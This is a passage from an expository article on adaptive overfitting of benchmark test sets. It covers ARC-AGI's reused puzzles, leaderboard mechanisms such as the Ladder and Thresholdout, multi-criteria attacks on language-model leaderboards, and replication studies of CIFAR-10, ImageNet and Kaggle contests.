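Repeated submissions can also overfit a hidden test set when everyone follows the rules. ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles designed by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Four competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private puzzles for both the live leaderboard and the final result. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), entrants had received on the order of 10,000 scores on these puzzles by the end of 2024. That figure is rough, as ARC Prize (2024) counted 17,789 entries in the 2024 contest alone.

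With 100 puzzles, the guaranteed margin would be as wide as ±25 points even for 10,000 models fixed in advance. For models adjusted in response to scores, the worst-case bound rules out nothing. Random answers would not help here, because a random grid is almost never right, but a team could still learn which kinds of puzzle were in the hidden set. Each extra puzzle solved raised the score by a full point, so if adding a component for, say, completing symmetrical patterns gained a point, the team had reason to build more components like it. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, warn that entrants could learn such traits "implicitly or explicitly" over thousands of submissions.

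There is little sign that reusing ARC's private puzzles inflated the best scores. The winning 2024 entry solved 53.5% of the reused puzzles and 56% of a separate set of 100 that the organisers introduced that year. The 2020 winner solved 20% of the reused set and 17% of the new one. These comparisons could easily miss overfitting of several points, because each score has a margin of error of up to about ±10 points and the two sets may not be equally difficult. *ARC Prize 2024* describes "a significant risk of overfitting", which *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) overstates by saying that ARC's creators consider the test already overfit.

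For 2025 the organisers replaced the puzzles and used 120 "semi-private" ones to score entries on the live leaderboard and another 120 private ones to decide the prizes. ARC Prize (2025) stated that it would report private scores only once, after the contest closed, and that teams would have to publish their solutions before seeing them. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams and a winning score of 24% on the private puzzles. Because no team could react to a private score during the contest, the bound for models fixed in advance again applies to the final ranking. With 120 puzzles, however, the margin of error for the winner's score alone is still almost ±8 points. The organisers kept this arrangement in 2026, which *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (ARC Prize, 2026) describes as the puzzles' last year in an official Kaggle contest.

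ARC Prize also tests commercial models on the semi-private puzzles, outside the contest. It tells AI companies in its testing policy not to use these evaluations as a development tool, and it plans a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

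## Leaderboard rules that limit overfitting

Organisers can reduce overfitting by releasing fewer or less precise scores. Most contests limit submissions, round scores, or hold back some test cases until the end. Since 2015, researchers have also designed leaderboards with mathematical guarantees that hold however entrants respond to their scores. In the worst case, these guarantees become much weaker when a leaderboard compares models on several criteria, as many language-model leaderboards do.

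### Caps, rounding and private splits

A cap on submissions limits what an entrant can learn, but the protection grows slowly as the cap tightens. Wacky boosting, the majority vote over random files, gains about 0.23√(k/n) from k submissions on n public cases. With 4,000 public cases, a limit of five submissions a day over a 90-day contest allows 450 submissions and a gain of about 7.7 points, and a limit of one a day still allows about 3.5 points. The tighter limit also removes four-fifths of honest teams' feedback and gives everyone a stronger motive to open extra accounts, as Baidu's team did.

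Rounding leaderboard scores mainly protects against an entrant who works out the test labels one at a time, because changing one answer would usually leave a score rounded to a whole point unchanged. To stop wacky boosting on a test set of 4,000 cases, an organiser would have to round scores to steps larger than about 1.6 points, and could then rarely tell the best entries apart.

A private split protects the final ranking much better, since no team can react to a score it has not seen. Blum and Hardt obtained the submission files from Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction contest, in which 200 teams made 1,785 usable submissions. Kaggle scored submissions on 3,600 of the 12,000 test cases during the contest and kept the other 8,400 for the end. The teams chose all their submissions without seeing a private score, so the bound for models fixed in advance applies to all of them. If the scores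 had been plain accuracies, all 1,785 private scores would have been within 2.6 points of the true scores with 95% confidence, however the teams had used the public leaderboard.

Splitting the test set makes the score on each part less precise. For a model that is right half the time, the margin of error would be ±1.6 points on the 3,600 public cases and ±1.1 on the 8,400 private ones, compared with ±0.9 on all 12,000. The public ranking also remains as easy to overfit as before, so a team that trusts it may choose the wrong model as its final entry.

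A private split also protects against overfitting only once, because after the organiser publishes the private scores, teams in a later contest on the same cases can choose methods that scored well on those cases. An organiser can start a new contest with new cases, as ARC Prize did in 2025, but a permanent benchmark has no end date at which to reveal private scores.

### The cost of a hidden test

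While a test set stays hidden, someone has to run the server that scores entries. The Neural Latents Benchmark, started in 2021, compares models of brain activity on seven sets of recordings. For more than four years, entrants uploaded predictions to EvalAI, a contest-hosting website that scored them against private data. In January 2026 the organisers announced that they could no longer host the contest there. They closed submissions and published the private data so that researchers could score their own models.

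The organisers acknowledged that this makes overfitting easier. EvalAI had limited how often a group could submit, and the organisers had not seen any group overfit by submitting repeatedly. They hoped that easier scoring would at least lead researchers to report more, such as results from several random starting points.

Researchers who use the benchmark now have to persuade readers that they did not tune their models on the test data. *GRAFT* (Ge and Xie, 2026) reports a record score of 0.3866 on one of the datasets, against 0.3862 for the previous best, a 2022 model. Even slight tuning on the test data could account for a lead that small. Ge and Xie state in the appendix that they made every choice using validation data, and they show that other ways of choosing which models to average give nearly the same score. Those checks cover only one of the many choices behind the result, and readers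 have to trust their statement about the rest.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for organisers who can keep a test hidden but want to let entrants submit as often as they like. It uses error rates, so lower scores are better. The organiser chooses a step η, such as 1 percentage point, and the program then does the following for each team:

1. Set the team's displayed score to infinity, so that any first submission counts as an improvement.
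2. When a submission arrives, calculate its error rate on the hidden cases.
3. If the error rate is below the displayed score minus η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and make that the new displayed score.
4. Otherwise, leave the displayed score unchanged.
5. Show the team its displayed score and wait for the next submission.

Here is how five invented submissions would fare with a step of 1 point:

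| Submission | Error on hidden cases | Error needed for a new score | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3% | any | 20% |
| 2 | 19.4% | below 19% | 20% |
| 3 | 18.7% | below 19% | 19% |
| 4 | 22.5% | below 18% | 19% |
| 5 | 17.8% | below 18% | 18% |

The second submission is 0.9 points better than the first, and the fourth is 3.8 points worse than the third. In both cases the team sees only that its displayed score has not changed, so it cannot tell a small improvement from a drop and cannot build on small gains that may be luck.

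Wacky boosting does badly against this rule because it needs feedback on hundreds of files. If an attacker submits 700 random files, only about seven on average will have a lower error than every earlier file, even if the organiser sets no minimum step, so the attacker can take a majority vote over about seven files instead of 350.

### Counting the possible feedback

The Ladder's guarantee covers every strategy a team could use. To prove this, Blum and Hardt count the different sequences of feedback that the team could receive.

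If a team follows a fixed rule for choosing its next submission, each possible sequence of scores could lead it to a different model. On an ordinary leaderboard with 4,000 cases, 700 submissions can produce about 10²⁵⁰⁰ sequences. Under the Ladder, the displayed score can only stay the same or fall by at least one step. With a step of 5 points, it has only 21 possible values, and 700 submissions can produce fewer than 10³⁹ sequences. Whenever the score stays the same, the team chooses its next submission without any new information from the test set.

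Like the worst-case bound for an ordinary leaderboard, the Ladder's guarantee covers every model the team might submit, and its margin depends on the logarithm of the number of possible models. That logarithm is about 60 times smaller under the Ladder. For 700 submissions and 4,000 cases, the guaranteed margin drops from 85 points to about 16, including the error that the 5-point step introduces. Sixteen points is still too wide to be useful in most contests, but ten times as many submissions would raise the margin only to about 18.

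The same count shows how the error depends on the size of the test set:

- With a step of η, the displayed score can fall about 1/η times, and each fall can happen at any of k submissions. The logarithm of the number of sequences is therefore roughly log(k)/η.
- For a list of that length, the largest gap between test error and true error is of order √(log(k)/(ηn)).
- The step adds an error of up to η, because the displayed score can lag behind the team's best result by that much.
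- A small step reduces the lag but allows more sequences. The two errors balance when η is about (log(k)/n)^(1/3).

The total error is then of order n^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors. Halving it takes eight times as many test cases, compared with four times as many for models fixed in advance.

The guarantee covers only the score of the best model so far. Other researchers have shown, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that no fast algorithm can give accurate scores to many more than n² models if an entrant chooses each one after seeing the previous scores. The Ladder avoids this limit because it gives most submissions no score.

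A leaderboard's protection against overfitting relies partly on each team having only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if an entrant has M accounts, the number of test cases needed to keep the error within ε is proportional to M/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The formula in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* implies that an organiser would have to collect 30 times as many cases if an entrant had 30 accounts. ImageNet's organisers attributed at least that many to Baidu's team. Blum and Hardt suggest that organisers who cannot police accounts run one copy of the Ladder for each place in the ranking instead of one for each team.

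### The Ladder without a fixed step

A good step is hard to choose before the contest starts, so Blum and Hardt also wrote a version that sets the step automatically. It compares each new submission with the team's previous best on the same cases and releases a score if the improvement is larger than one standard error of the difference. If the two submissions differ on 10% of 4,000 cases, the improvement has to exceed 0.5 points. A single equally good submission would pass this lenient test about 15% of the time. The test's usual statistical justification can also fail from the second submission on, because the team may have chosen that submission in response to an earlier score. Blum and Hardt call their use of the test a heuristic.

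In their simulated attack on 4,000 public labels, this version's displayed score was off by no more than the score of the luckiest random file would be. This was true even though they had adapted the attack to the Ladder by taking the vote only over files that had improved the displayed score.

They then ran the 1,785 real Photo Quality submissions through the Ladder to see whether it would distort an honest contest. In the private leaderboard's top ten, only the sixth and eighth entries changed places. On the public leaderboard, the fifth, sixth and seventh changed order. Most of the top ten were too close to separate statistically anyway. The test provides little evidence about the Ladder's benefits, because the contest had shown little overfitting. It also couldn't show how teams would behave with less feedback, because these teams had chosen their submissions after seeing Kaggle's ordinary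 scores.

### Adding noise

An entrant who already knows some of the answers can get more out of the Ladder. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, describes an attack in which the entrant is almost certain of the labels for an easy part of the test set and guesses the rest at random. The entrant starts by getting the easy cases wrong on purpose, then corrects some of them in each submission. Each submission now beats the last by enough to get a score, and the entrant can subtract the known part to find out how well the random guesses did. Hardt uses this idea to prove that no leaderboard can have an error below order n^(−1/3) if the scores it releases are close to the actual test scores.

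Hardt's Shaky Ladder adds random noise both to the comparison with the previous best score and to the score it releases. This lowers the error to order n^(−0.4), again ignoring logarithms, so halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many cases instead of eight. In simulation, most of the attack's effect disappeared once the noise was about three times as large as the chance variation in a random file's score. On 4,000 cases, noise of that size is about 2.4 points, which is enough to change the order of entries with similar scores.

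With k submitted models and n test examples, no leaderboard can guarantee an error below order √(log(k)/n), even if the models are fixed in advance. Hardt conjectured that some rule achieves an error of order n^(−1/2), but proved that any improvement on n^(−0.4) would also be progress on the more general problem of answering every question an analyst asks about a dataset.

### The reusable holdout

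Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had worked on that general problem shortly before, and their work inspired the Ladder. An analyst developing a model may want to check many things besides its final accuracy, such as whether a particular measurement really predicts the label. In Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, the analyst has free use of the training set but can consult the holdout set only through a program called Thresholdout. For each quantity the analyst asks about, the program does the following:

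1. Calculate the quantity on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two values differ by less than a threshold, return the training value. (The program adds a little noise to the threshold.)
3. If they differ by more, return the holdout value with some noise added, and deduct one from a budget.
4. Once the budget is spent, stop answering.

With a threshold of 4 points, for example, an analyst whose model has 80% accuracy on the training set and 79% on the holdout set would get the answer 80% and learn only that the two values are close. If the model had 90% on the training set and 79% on the holdout set, the analyst would get an answer near 79% and have one fewer such answer left.

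The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any member of it. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing one record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. If an analyst sees the holdout set only through such an algorithm, changing any one case would probably not have changed the analyst's choices, so the analyst cannot have fitted the model closely to individual cases. Dwork and colleagues prove that when a quantity is chosen this way, its average on n cases differs from its true mean by more than ε with probability at most 6exp(−ε²n). This bound is only somewhat weaker than Hoeffding's 2exp(−2ε²n), which requires the analyst to choose the quantity in advance.

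The number of questions that Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits stays well below the square of that size. However, to guarantee answers to 1,000 questions within 5 percentage points when the analyst overfits up to ten times, the proof requires a holdout set of about 70 million cases. If the 1,000 questions are fixed in advance, about 2,100 cases are enough.

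Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on artificial data with no pattern to find. They generated 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random yes-or-no label, and put half in the training set and half in the holdout set. A simulated analyst kept the measurements that were correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, chose the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set, and combined them into a classifier. Because the labels were random, no classifier could be expected to get more than 50% of new cases right. The analyst's classifier scored over 63% on the ordinary holdout set, because the analyst had already used that set to choose the measurements. When the analyst used the holdout set only through Thresholdout, the classifier did not overfit to it.

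In a second experiment, 20 of the measurements had a weak but real correlation with the label. Thresholdout still let the analyst find a good classifier, so it had not hidden all the useful information. Both experiments used a lower threshold than the proof requires and a different kind of noise, so their success is evidence that the method can work when its guarantee doesn't apply.

Thresholdout is better suited to a team that controls its own data than to a public contest, where the organiser receives only a file of predictions and has no training score to compare with the holdout score. The proof still holds if another initial guess replaces the training score, so an organiser could ask entrants to submit a predicted score with each file.

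### Many ways to be best

The Ladder works because few submissions set a record. When users weigh several criteria differently, more submissions set a record for at least one user. Suppose one model gets 10% of mathematics questions and 90% of programming questions wrong, the next gets 40% of each wrong, and a third gets 90% of mathematics and 10% of programming wrong. With equal weights, their average errors are 50%, 40% and 50%, so the third model sets no record. But for a user who cares only about programming, it is the best so far by 30 percentage points.

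Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, analyse a leaderboard that scores submissions on several criteria and must give the best score so far under any weighting of them a user asks for. They calculate that, in the worst case, staying accurate over k submissions takes on the order of log(k) test cases if the number of criteria is fixed, as with a single score. This rises to order √k once the number of criteria reaches some constant multiple of log(k). Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles log(k) but multiplies √k by about 32.

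Such a small number of criteria is enough because the longest possible run of models, each beating all earlier ones by a set margin under some weighting, grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Allouah and Duchi call the length of this run the frontier capacity. When it reaches k, every submission can be the best under some weighting. The leaderboard then has to release information after every submission, and an entrant can use it to learn how well each one happened to fit the test cases. This makes the task as hard as scoring every submission accurately.

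Allouah and Duchi prove that the requirement is still of order √k when the leaderboard hides the scores and names only an approximately best model. Letting users compare models on only one criterion at a time helps more, because the requirement then reaches √k only when the number of criteria is of order k, instead of log(k).

### Attacks on four language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved results from four benchmarks: HELM Capabilities and HELM Lite, two collections of varied tests; LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions; and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models that anyone can download. Each benchmark has five to ten criteria.

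Their attack resembles the Heritage Health simulation, which mixed two existing entries at random. The attacker picks two real models with different strengths and submits thousands of routers, which are rules that choose one of the two models to answer each question. These routers choose at random. The attacker then builds a final router by majority vote among those that the leaderboard's feedback favoured. Allouah and Duchi compared two kinds of feedback:

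- With single-score feedback, the leaderboard shows a router's average score only if it beats every earlier average.
- With Pareto feedback, it shows a router's score on every criterion, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one.

They repeated the experiment 250 times, each time splitting the questions differently into a set that the attacker could submit to repeatedly and a held-out set. In each trial they recorded the largest gap between the best published score and the best score on the held-out questions. The table shows the 90th percentile of these gaps and the share of trials with a "false winner", where the final router came first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

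| Benchmark | Gap, Pareto feedback | Gap, single score | False winners, Pareto feedback | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.36 points | 3.86 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The final router did not come first on the held-out questions in any trial. The reason Pareto feedback helps the attacker is clearest on HELM Lite, where about 13,000 of nearly 33,000 random routers per trial received Pareto feedback, while in almost every trial none received single-score feedback.

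Some of each gap is sampling error. On HELM Lite, the attacker learned almost nothing from single-score feedback, so most of that 2-point gap must be due to chance. The reused sets were also small; LiveBench's had only 204 questions for 2,048 submissions. A false winner on the Open LLM Leaderboard had to beat only the seven real models in the experiment. The difference between the two kinds of feedback is better evidence than the size of either gap, because both attacks used the same routers on the same questions.

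Requiring a minimum improvement reduced the rate of false winners, but less with Pareto feedback. When the leaderboard on HELM Capabilities ignored improvements of half a point or less, the rate fell to 8.4% with a single score and 66.8% with Pareto feedback. Larger minimums reduced the rate further, but they also hid real improvements and eventually made the published scores less accurate.

### The Frontier Ladder

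Allouah and Duchi propose the Frontier Ladder, a version of the Ladder for several criteria. It keeps a list of score profiles, each containing one model's scores on all the criteria. A new profile joins the list only if it beats every profile already on the list by a margin under at least one weighting of the criteria that users may request. The Frontier Ladder adds noise to this test and to each profile it keeps, and it limits how many profiles the list can hold. When a user requests a weighting, it returns the best score on the list under that weighting.

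The program has to consider every allowed weighting, because a model that looks useless to one user may be the best one for another. If it tested the third model in the earlier example only on mathematics, it would discard the model a programmer would want.

For a small, fixed number of criteria, the Frontier Ladder keeps the slow, logarithmic growth in the number of test cases. The proof offers little in practice, because its general limit on the number of profiles is about 3 × 10¹⁴ for five criteria and a tolerance of 5 points, far more than the number of submissions any benchmark will receive. Allouah and Duchi leave open whether a simpler method could work with realistic test sets.

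Their results weaken one explanation for why years of test-set reuse have done so little visible harm. Blum and Hardt had suggested that researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder. With several criteria, a researcher can respond only to clear improvements and still receive a great deal of feedback. But the attacks used thousands of random routers designed to exploit the leaderboard, whereas developers mostly submit models they expect to be better. Allouah and Duchi say they do not know how often this problem arises in ordinary development. To find out, researchers would have to trace which comparisons influenced later models and check whether the resulting gains persist on new questions.

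## How much overfitting real benchmarks show

To find out whether years of reuse have inflated a benchmark's scores, researchers need test cases on which no team has received feedback. They can collect new cases by the benchmark's original procedure, recover cases that its creators never released, or use the private split of a finished contest. All three kinds of study have found far less adaptive overfitting than the worst-case bounds allow, although some contests with very small test sets have shown more.

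### New test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht and colleagues repeated the procedures used to build the CIFAR-10 test set and ImageNet's usual evaluation set, both of which researchers had reused for almost a decade. For CIFAR-10 they went back to Tiny Images, the collection of 80 million small pictures that the original images came from. Tiny Images groups its pictures under about 75,000 keywords, and each CIFAR-10 class draws on several, so the team matched the original mix of keywords. Two graduate students on the team then followed the original labelling instructions, and the finished set had 2,000 new images.

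For ImageNet, the team collected photographs uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr at around the same time as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, looked at grids of 48 photographs and selected those that showed a given class, such as a goldfish. At least ten workers saw each photograph. The share who selected it is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how easy the object is to recognise. The grids also included some original ImageNet photographs, so the team could estimate their selection frequencies and choose new photographs with a similar spread of frequencies. After removing mislabelled images by hand, the team had ten new photographs for each of the 1,000 classes.

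The team deliberately kept both new sets smaller than the originals, because the creators of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet might already have used up the clearest images. In that case, a large new set would have contained too many hard ones.

Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by about 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table gives some examples, including, for each benchmark, one older method that does not use a deep network.

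| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment (best) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (best) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (2012 winner) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors (older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

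These are large drops. On a more lenient measure, which counts an answer as correct if any of the model's five best guesses is right, the best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, about the level of the 2013 challenge winner.

The rankings, however, hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first, and the best ImageNet model fell only to third place, in a near tie. On both benchmarks, a straight line predicts a model's new accuracy well from its original accuracy (in percent):

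- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

The slopes mean that a model that scored one point higher than another on the original test typically scored 1.69 points higher on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.11 points higher on the new ImageNet photographs.

### Three possible causes

Recht and colleagues write the drop as a sum of three gaps:

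- The adaptivity gap, which measures adaptive overfitting, is the model's score on the original test minus its true score on the original population.
- The distribution gap is the model's true score on the original population minus its true score on the population that the new images represent.
- The sampling gap is the model's true score on the new population minus its score on the new test set.

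The sampling gap is too small to explain the results, since the margin of error for 10,000 new images is at most about 1 percentage point. The other two gaps cannot be separated for a single model, because nobody knows its true score on the original population.

Comparing many models helps show how much overfitting occurred, because the more accurate models mostly came later, after researchers had spent more years tuning designs on the same test images. Both fitted slopes are above 1, and the best models lost less accuracy than most. If overfitting had produced a fifth of every point gained on the old images, the slope would have been about 0.8, meaning a gain of only 0.8 points on the new images for each point on the old ones, and the newest models would have lost the most accuracy.

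This argument does not rule out every kind of overfitting. Recht and colleagues point out that reuse could have inflated all the scores by about the same amount, which would leave the slope unchanged. Checking for that would require new cases from exactly the same population, so they suggest that benchmark creators keep an extra test set hidden for several years.

A slope above 1 also doesn't show that newer models handle new images better, because harder images alone can produce one. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between a classifier's skill and an image's difficulty. If the new images are all harder by the same amount, every classifier falls by the same distance on the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The published accuracies fit this well.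 On CIFAR-10, the best model and the random-features method both fall by 0.45 on the probit scale. The best model loses only 2.9 percentage points of accuracy because few of its correct answers were borderline, while the weaker method loses 12.5. On ImageNet, the models in the table fall by 0.32 to 0.36 on the probit scale. Uniformly harder images would therefore explain most of the pattern, with little or no overfitting that grew as models improved.

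The team also tested how much the choice of photographs mattered. It made two more ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr pool, using photographs that more workers had selected. The average selection frequency was 0.73 in the main new set, 0.85 in the second and 0.93 in the third. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the main set, 3.2 points lower on the second and 2.1 points higher on the third. All three sets had correct labels, so changing how the team picked valid photographs moved the scores by about 14 points, roughly the whole range of accuracies among the networks that came after AlexNet.

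### A bias in the new ImageNet set

Models classified the photographs in the main new set much less accurately than the originals, even though workers had selected the new photographs slightly more often (73% against 71%). Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of this drop in accuracy to the small number of workers who had judged each photograph.

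Ten workers can give only a rough estimate of how recognisable a photograph is. The Flickr pool contained many poor examples, whereas ImageNet's creators had already filtered their photographs. A Flickr photograph selected by eight of ten workers was therefore more likely to have reached that count by luck than an ImageNet photograph with the same count. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to tossing a pile of ordinary coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The chosen coins have the same record as two-headed coins, but they will land heads only half the time in later tosses.

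In their mathematical model, the bias shrinks slowly as more workers rate each photograph. If selection frequencies in the pool follow a symmetrical hump (a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 2), a set matched with ten workers per photograph is like a mixture of 71% ImageNet-quality photographs and 29% unfiltered ones. With 40 workers, the mixture would still be 9% unfiltered.

Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each photograph. The workers selected the original ImageNet photographs 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7% of the time, so the new set was harder after all. The team then estimated how accurate the models would have been if the two sets had been equally recognisable:

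- Weighting the new photographs by the 40 workers' judgements reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Even 40 judgements are noisy, so this estimate still contains some of the same bias.
- A standard correction called the jackknife, which estimates the bias by leaving out one worker at a time, reduced the drop to 4.6 points.
- A full statistical model of the workers' errors reduced it to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

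On the last estimate, differences in selection frequency account for 8.1 of the 11.7 points. The remaining 3.6 could include adaptive overfitting, other differences between the photographs, or both. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that some of it is also bias from the replication, because they did not allow for some workers selecting more photographs than others regardless of what the images show. Overfitting of 3.6 points would be a sizeable error, but the data give no particular reason to think that overfitting explains the whole remainder.

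The correction also weakens the argument from the slope. Engstrom and colleagues measured a slope of 1.13 before the correction and 1.01 (±0.09) afterwards. If the true slope were 0.92, the bottom of that range, about 2 of the 26 points separating AlexNet from the best model would be specific to the original test images, and the other 24 would carry over to new images.

### Recovered digits and private contest scores

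MNIST's creators prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000. Yadav and Bottou later reconstructed the other 50,000 from the original NIST collection. Classifiers had slightly different error rates on the reconstructed digits but stayed in broadly the same order. Mania and colleagues describe the result as showing no overfitting.

Contests with a private split offer an even better comparison. The organiser divides the test cases at random, so the public and private sets come from the same distribution, and any systematic drop from public to private scores is a fairly direct estimate of adaptive overfitting.

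*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Its most detailed analysis covered the 34 contests scored by accuracy, beginning with all the submissions in each. In 33 of the 34, public and private scores rose together, and the line fitted to them was close to the line where the two scores are equal. If overfitting had been widespread, private scores would have levelled off while public scores kept rising.

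The largest of these contests, on predicting voting outcomes, had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 public cases. If the labels had been yes-or-no and one entrant had used all those submissions for wacky boosting, the public score would have been about 8.6 points too high. The actual public and private scores agreed closely, even among the best submissions.

The team then looked at only the top 10% of submissions by public score, where overfitting should be greatest. In two of the four largest contests, the public and private scores differed by about 1 point. The public scores were higher in a contest run by the insurer Allstate, as expected from overfitting, but the private scores were higher in a speech recognition contest.

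Finally, the researchers calculated how often gaps as large as the ones they saw would arise if each submission's right and wrong answers were divided at random between the public and private splits. Large gaps were more common than predicted. They were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, as they would be if feedback had caused some overfitting.

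These statistical tests can exaggerate the problem. They assume that every submission has its own random split, but all the submissions in a contest share one, and many entrants use the same software and make similar mistakes. The tests also detect tiny effects when the test set is large. The Allstate contest had nearly 200,000 test cases, so chance alone would typically produce a gap of only about 0.24 points. A gap of 1 point is therefore clear evidence of a difference, though a small one for most purposes. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that mild overfitting probably occurred in some contests but did not change which submissions were among the best.

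Five contests had much larger gaps, and all of them had unusual test sets. In one, on detecting surfaces with a robot, the organisers confirmed that the way they divided the cases did not make the public and private sets comparable. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Of the other three, one had only 90 public cases, and the other two had only 209 and 100 private cases. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum.

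They also question whether limits on test-set reuse make results more reliable. The contest results cannot resolve this question, because entrants worked under Kaggle's rules, including its limits on submissions. The results show that overfitting was small under those rules, but they are weaker evidence of what would happen without them.

### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Many research projects have no private split. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists widely used programs that choose a model's settings on the same cases they use to report its score, including the official ImageNet example for the PyTorch software library and the original code for BERT, a 2018 language model.

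To measure the effect, Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on five small or medium-sized tasks: CIFAR-10, a simplified version of MNIST called MNIST-1D, and three language tasks. They used eight network designs for each task and repeated the following procedure 30 times for each design:

1. Divide the data afresh into training, validation and test sets.
2. Train 30 versions of the network with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step shifts the network's numbers.
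3. Pick the version with the best validation score and the version with the best test score.
4. Compare the test scores of the two.

Both choices come from the same 30 trained networks, so any difference is due to choosing on the test set. The table shows results for three of the tasks, including MRPC, in which the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. The gain is the average for each design, and the run-to-run variation is the standard deviation of that design's test score when the team chose on validation data.

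| Task | Gain from choosing on test data | Run-to-run variation | Runs with no gain | Changes in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 0.72 to 1.56 points | 1.76 to 2.54 points | 41% | none |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.21 to 0.29 | 48% | none |
| MRPC | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.21 to 1.41 | 13% | one pair of neighbours |

The gains were small mainly because the same version often came first on both sets. Even when the team tried 100 settings with one of the MNIST-1D networks, 53% of runs showed no gain, so the number of versions does not fully explain this. The team also tested its chosen CIFAR-10 settings on the 2,000 new images that Recht and colleagues had collected. On those images, the settings chosen on test data did not beat the others by more than ordinary variation, so the apparent gain had been overfitting.

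Fregonara and colleagues argue that researchers should be able to tune on test data as long as they say so, since the rankings hardly change if everyone does it. But the rankings can easily change if only some researchers do. On MRPC, the best design scored 86.2% and the second best 86.0% when the team used validation data to choose both. If the team had used test data to choose only the second, it would have scored 87.1% and appeared clearly ahead. A reader comparing results from different papers often cannot tell whether each team tuned on validation or test data.

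The experiment also covers only one search at a time. The team chose settings at random, whereas people and many automated search programs use earlier test scores to decide what to try next. The experiment did not reproduce the effect of thousands of researchers building on each other's published results either. The Kaggle study and the replications are better evidence about that effect.

### A contest with 103 public cases

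A 2026 Kaggle contest shows how quickly feedback becomes unreliable when a test set is small. Entrants had to measure muscle thickness and the length and angle of muscle fibres in ultrasound images. The test set had 309 images, with 103 in the public split and 206 in the private one. The score averaged the measurement errors, so lower was better.

*Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (Kooklan, 2026) describes an entry that finished 69th out of 690 teams. Kooklan often changed one thing at a time, and so could compare the effects of 65 separate changes on the public and private images. In the early stages, when Kooklan was building the measuring program, 17 of 24 changes had effects in the same direction on both sets of images. When Kooklan was combining the program's results with other people's, 19 of 21 did. Of 20 late corrections, mostly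 small adjustments to the measurements, only 9 did, about what chance would give.

The corrections in the final entry improved its public score by 0.00921 but worsened its private score by 0.00025. As a precaution against overfitting, Kooklan had also prepared a simpler version that used the same adjustment for every type of scanner. It did even worse on the private images, because Kooklan had chosen that adjustment using the same 103 public images.

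Most of the late corrections changed the public score by only 0.002 to 0.004. Kooklan estimates that chance typically moved such a result by 0.005 to 0.008, so a correction that raised the public score would have been a real improvement only 60 to 70% of the time. The estimate is rough, since many of the changes overlap and the private split is also small.

The gap between the entry's overall scores, 0.239 on the public split and 0.276 on the private one, exaggerates the overfitting. Another participant's program, which Kooklan ran without changes, also scored 0.034 worse on the private images. Its author may have tuned it on public scores too, but the private images may also have been harder. The comparison of single changes avoids most of this problem because it compares two versions on the same images.

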